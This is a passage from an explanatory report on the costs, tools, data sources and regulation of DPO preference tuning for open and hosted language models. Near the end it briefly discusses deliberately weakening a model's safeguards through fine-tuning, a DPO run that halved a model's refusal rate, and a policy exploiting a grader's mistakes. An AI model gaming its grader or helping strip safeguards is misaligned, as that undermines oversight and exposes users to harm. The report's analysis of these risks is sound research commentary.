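A hosted service's prices lead to a similar figure. Together AI's *Together Fine-Tuning Platform, Now With Preference Optimization and Continued Training* (2025) lists \$0.48 per million tokens for training adapters on models of up to 16 billion parameters. DPO costs 2.5 times as much, or \$1.20. UltraFeedback's responses average 305 tokens, so a pair might take about 1,000 tokens if each response comes with its own copy of a 200-token prompt. Three passes over 64,000 pairs would then use 192 million tokens and cost about \$230. Training all the weights instead of adapters would cost about \$260.

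Training adapters on a 70-billion-parameter model with this dataset would cost about \$1,400 at the same company's rates for larger models. A small project with 2,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about \$7.

These estimates leave out supervised fine-tuning, evaluation and failed attempts. Hugging Face used 60 runs to compare DPO, IPO and KTO, and that many runs at \$230 each would cost nearly \$14,000. Since good settings often don't carry over from one dataset to another, a careful developer will need several runs. Prices may also have changed since April 2025, when Together AI advertised no minimum charge. Its *Fine-tuning pricing* now lists a minimum of \$4 for most models. The company also charges by the minute for running the finished model on a dedicated server, which could soon cost more than the training.

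### TRL and the other libraries

Most people who tune a model on their own hardware don't write their own training code. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a library with more than 75 training methods, including DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. The library runs on a single GPU and supports adapters and quantisation. Two other popular tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, build on TRL.

Hugging Face divides the library's methods into a stable part and an experimental part, based on how widely people use them and how much work they take to maintain. DPO is in the stable part, where Hugging Face promises not to break users' code without warning. KTO and ORPO were in the experimental part when version 1.0 came out in March 2026, although KTO was a candidate for promotion to the stable part. A developer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could use KTO, but with less assurance that the code would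 keep working after an update.

Hugging Face reports 3 million downloads of TRL a month. The number of people who use it must be far smaller, since automated systems often install the same library repeatedly. Many users also use TRL only for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Hugging Face says it can't measure the library's full reach because most projects that use it are private.

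The same problem makes it hard to count the models tuned with DPO or find out who made them. The known examples are varied. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert mentions a version of Mistral-7B from Snorkel AI and a similar model that another company, Contextual, trained with KTO. Starling Beta, which used PPO, started from a chat model that a different organisation had already tuned. Together AI describes a customer, Protege AI, that tunes models for its own business clients and updates them regularly.

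All these examples come from a vendor and a researcher who follows the best-known models, so we can't tell from them how many tuned models come from individuals or from communities that work in smaller languages. Those communities also get less from the shared datasets. After DPO on mostly English data, the largest Tülu 2 model lost about a third of its score on a multilingual test, so a group working in another language may need to write its own preference pairs.

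### Hosted tuning

Customers of hosted services don't need their own GPU. They upload preference pairs, and the company runs the training. By late 2026, OpenAI was closing its service, while Google and Together AI still offered theirs.

OpenAI's version was simple to use. According to OpenAI's guide to DPO, customers supply a prompt with a preferred and a non-preferred answer, and can set $\beta$ between 0 and 2 or let the platform choose it. The service accepts only text, with one turn of conversation per example.

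OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

They can keep using their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. For tuned versions of GPT-4.1-nano, that date is 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommends switching to GPT-5.4-nano, a newer model without their tuning. Some may find that it follows instructions well enough that they don't need tuning. Others will have to collect new preference data or move to another company.

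Google still sells preference tuning for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that trains adapters on up to 10 million text examples. Google strongly recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, usually for one or two epochs, which is close to what Rafailov and colleagues originally advised. Google calls the method DPO in its forum post *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*.

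Microsoft published a guide to DPO on its Foundry platform in February 2026. It also retires old models, and is scheduled to retire three GPT-4.1 models on 14 October 2026. A customer who tunes a closed model on someone else's platform always faces the risk that the provider will retire it.

Together AI tunes open models instead, and customers can download the result and run it elsewhere. This protects them if the service closes, but it also means Together AI can't control what they do with the model afterwards.

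Universities now treat preference tuning as fairly routine. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, lists it as one of four common fine-tuning tasks, alongside classification, instruction following and conversation. The guide recommends the university's own computers for sensitive data and hosted services for people who want little set-up.

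### Has reinforcement learning become just as easy?

Newer tools have gone part of the way towards making online reinforcement learning as accessible as DPO, and to that extent DPO deserves less of the credit for widening access. TRL's stable methods include GRPO and a close relative, RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. TRL also includes PPO, but Hugging Face does not name it among the stable methods.

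The table follows Hugging Face's own comparison of TRL with other tools. Some entries are matters of opinion, and Hugging Face has an interest in the result.

| Tool | Preference losses | Reinforcement learning | What the user has to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | One GPU and standard software |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL | PPO, through TRL | A single script |
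| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Ray, a system that coordinates many processes |
| veRL | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Ray and a separate text generator |
| Tinker | Building blocks only | Building blocks only | Nothing, because the company hosts it |

The tools for large-scale reinforcement learning are still demanding. veRL has handled a model with 671 billion parameters, but Hugging Face rates its setup burden as very high. In TRL, GRPO normally updates the model only after every response is finished, so the slowest step limits training speed. Hugging Face is working on a version that generates responses and trains at the same time.

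Hosted reinforcement learning is also spreading. In April 2026, Microsoft made its service for OpenAI's o4-mini available from more than 13 regions at a lower price (Microsoft, 2026). It also let customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders, which score the responses during training. A grader can judge answers to questions with no single correct solution, so the customer doesn't have to train a reward model. But someone still has to write good grading instructions and check that the policy isn't exploiting the grader's mistakes.

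For maths, code and other tasks with checkable answers, a newcomer in 2026 could reasonably start with GRPO and never use DPO. For matters of taste, such as the two beach summaries, DPO is still the simplest way to learn from recorded choices.

DPO may therefore have contributed to access mainly by speeding it up. Lambert compares the excitement over DPO methods in 2024 to that over reinforcement learning in 2025. Without DPO, small groups might have had to wait until 2025 to run preference tuning themselves. Even then, they would have relied on adapters and open base models, which others had developed for other reasons.

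### Where do the labels come from?

Human labels cost far more than computing power. If a person takes three minutes to compare two responses, labeling 64,000 pairs takes 3,200 hours. At \$20 an hour, that comes to \$64,000, nearly 280 times the estimated price of the DPO run. The time and the wage are both assumptions, but the difference is so large that labels would still cost more under better estimates.

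This is why most small projects use AI feedback. According to Lambert, most modern DPO uses preferences labelled by a strong model. A group with little money can download UltraFeedback for free or pay a company for labels from a newer model. So although DPO let outsiders do their own training, many still depend on the largest laboratories to decide which answers are better.

Lambert explains in Interconnects that the chosen responses in a dataset often come from an OpenAI model or sound like one, because GPT-4 prefers text like its own. Many of the rejected responses come from weaker open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. After enough training on this data, he says, the model writes longer answers in a style close to GPT-4's, even if nobody on the project wanted that.

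Lambert wrote in 2024 that training on such data technically violated the licences or terms of service of the models used to produce it. As far as he knew, only Mistral AI did not restrict training on its models' output. Developers did it anyway, and he expected them to continue. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, also from 2024, he was optimistic about open models partly because he no longer saw a threat of substantial litigation from OpenAI or its competitors.

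Providers can change their terms at any time, so a developer has to check the current ones. A company with lawyers and investors may also be less willing than a student to rely on a rule not being enforced. Developers can reduce the risk by using an open model as the judge, which worked about as well as GPT-4o for Tülu 3. Open models have their own licences, but nobody can withdraw a copy that a developer has already downloaded.

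Preference datasets also differ in whose preferences they represent. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, and StackLLaMA from people who voted on Stack Exchange. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues chose four qualities for GPT-4 to score, none of which directly measures whether an answer could cause harm. Every project that reuses the dataset inherits both that choice and GPT-4's preferences.

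Shared datasets therefore make models more alike than the number of developers would suggest. A hundred groups could each train a model on UltraFeedback without adding any new opinions about what a good answer is. But a school, hospital or language community can now train a model on pairs it writes itself. In 100 hours, its members could label 2,000 pairs at the rate above, and training on them would cost a few dollars.

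Companies with a widely used product have an advantage here because their users supply feedback for free. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert points out that thumbs-up data are easy for industry to collect but less available to academics. KTO is therefore most useful to organisations that already have many users.

### What money for GPUs doesn't buy

A developer who tunes a model needs someone else's base weights, because pretraining costs vastly more than DPO and changing the loss function doesn't make pretraining cheaper. If the few companies that release strong base models stopped, outsiders would have only the existing ones.

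Reliable evaluation is also scarce, though this shortage is less obvious. AlpacaEval and similar tests are cheap to run, but their judges score longer answers and familiar styles higher. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert calls the scores in papers where small open models appear to beat GPT-4 obviously meaningless. He also quotes Qwen's developers, who found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. In Interconnects, he calls even his own team's PPO models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", despite their high AlpacaEval scores.

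Human evaluation is better but slow. A developer needs several hundred comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split, and must repeat them for each version of the model. Large companies can instead test a new model with real users.

Skill is scarce as well. Hugging Face says that people often decide a run is working because the loss goes down and a few samples look better. It plans to have TRL print warnings that a beginner can act on, for example when all the responses in a group get nearly the same reward and the model has stopped learning. Such warnings could help developers catch some failed runs, but they wouldn't show whether the preference data reward the right things.

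Because of these shortages, being able to tune a model doesn't mean being able to match the best ones. In mid-2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open attempts at 70 billion parameters were still well below Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. Tülu 3 closed much of that gap for Llama 3.1 a few months later, but that work involved a large team and more than 300,000 preference pairs.

### What outsiders can do for safety

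Much of what researchers know about DPO's safety problems comes from experiments on open models. Other groups can repeat Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, for example, because the models are public and the training is cheap. If only a few companies could run preference tuning, outsiders would have to rely on those companies' reports of how well it works.

Developers can also add their own safety training. According to Lambert in Interconnects, the data for a request the model should not answer usually has a refusal as the chosen response and an answer as the rejected one. Pairs can also teach the model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A hospital or school could use such pairs to set stricter limits than the original developer did, or to correct refusals that interfere with its work.

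Many developers don't do this. Tunstall and colleagues say they focused mainly on helpfulness and did not consider whether Zephyr might produce harmful output or give illegal advice. They left the problem to future work, explaining that suitable safety data was harder to create because their approach relied on the output of publicly available models. Other projects used Zephyr as a template, so developers who copied the recipe unchanged made the same omission.

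Tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's existing safeguards. Safety scores fell sharply when a Tülu 2 model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and slightly during DPO on the smallest Tülu 3 model. A developer who measures only helpfulness would miss both drops.

Some people will weaken a model's safeguards on purpose. A hosted service can limit this because it keeps the weights. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model from use if too many answers in any category fail. People who train a model on their own computer don't have to run such a test. Once someone has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

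DPO probably adds little to this risk, because a determined person could already change a model's behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, which is at least as easy to run, or look for a model with weak safeguards that somebody else has released. The release of strong base weights adds much more, and a developer has no technical way to attach lasting conditions to them.

### The case for openness and the case for caution

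The strongest case for openness is in research. Outside groups have found flaws in preference tuning, tested fixes and published the data others need to check the results. Openness also lets more people decide how a model should behave. Without it, a handful of companies would choose the labellers, the instructions and the limits for everyone.

Those who favour caution can point out that these benefits depend on work that many developers skip. Few small projects have time to test for harmful answers, and their users may assume that a polished chatbot is safe. The harm a mistake can do also grows with the model's abilities. A careless release of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 could do only limited damage, but the same training code works on much stronger open models.

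The two cases conflict less over preference tuning than over releasing weights. Once a strong model is public, making DPO harder to run would hinder people who want to add safeguards at least as much as those who want to remove them. It is better to make safety work easier by including safety pairs in shared datasets and safety tests in standard libraries. Developers should be most cautious when deciding whether to publish the base model, and should take into account that others will be able to change its behaviour cheaply.

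### Do Europe's rules reach a run this small?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

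Developers who tune an existing model may not know how much compute the original took. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed thresholds of a third of $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single calculations) for most models and a third of $10^{25}$ for the most capable ones, those with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says these apply when the developer tuning the model can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute.

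A run like Zephyr's is nowhere near the lower threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running the reference model takes about two more. For 7 billion parameters and 192 million tokens, that makes

$$8 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (1.92\times10^{8}) \approx 1.1\times10^{19}$$

operations. The threshold is about $3.3\times10^{22}$, roughly 3,000 times as high. Even if all 16 of Zephyr's GPUs had worked at their maximum speed for four hours, they would have reached only about $7\times10^{19}$. DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model with the same data would still fall short by a factor of about 300.

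A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has fairly light duties. They cover only the modification, so the modifier has to document the added data and compute but not the original training. Modifiers of systemic-risk models, however, have to meet all the obligations for such models, including notifying the Commission.

Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the threshold as a presumption about when a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the final assessment made case by case. According to the guidelines, few current modifications are likely to reach it. The Act also regulates some uses of AI regardless of how much compute the training used, so a company that builds a tuned model into a product may have other duties. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that recent amendments have postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

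Compute is easy to count, and a high threshold spares students and small companies a lot of paperwork. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Razin and colleagues' DPO run more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate using a tiny fraction of the compute that would make someone a provider.
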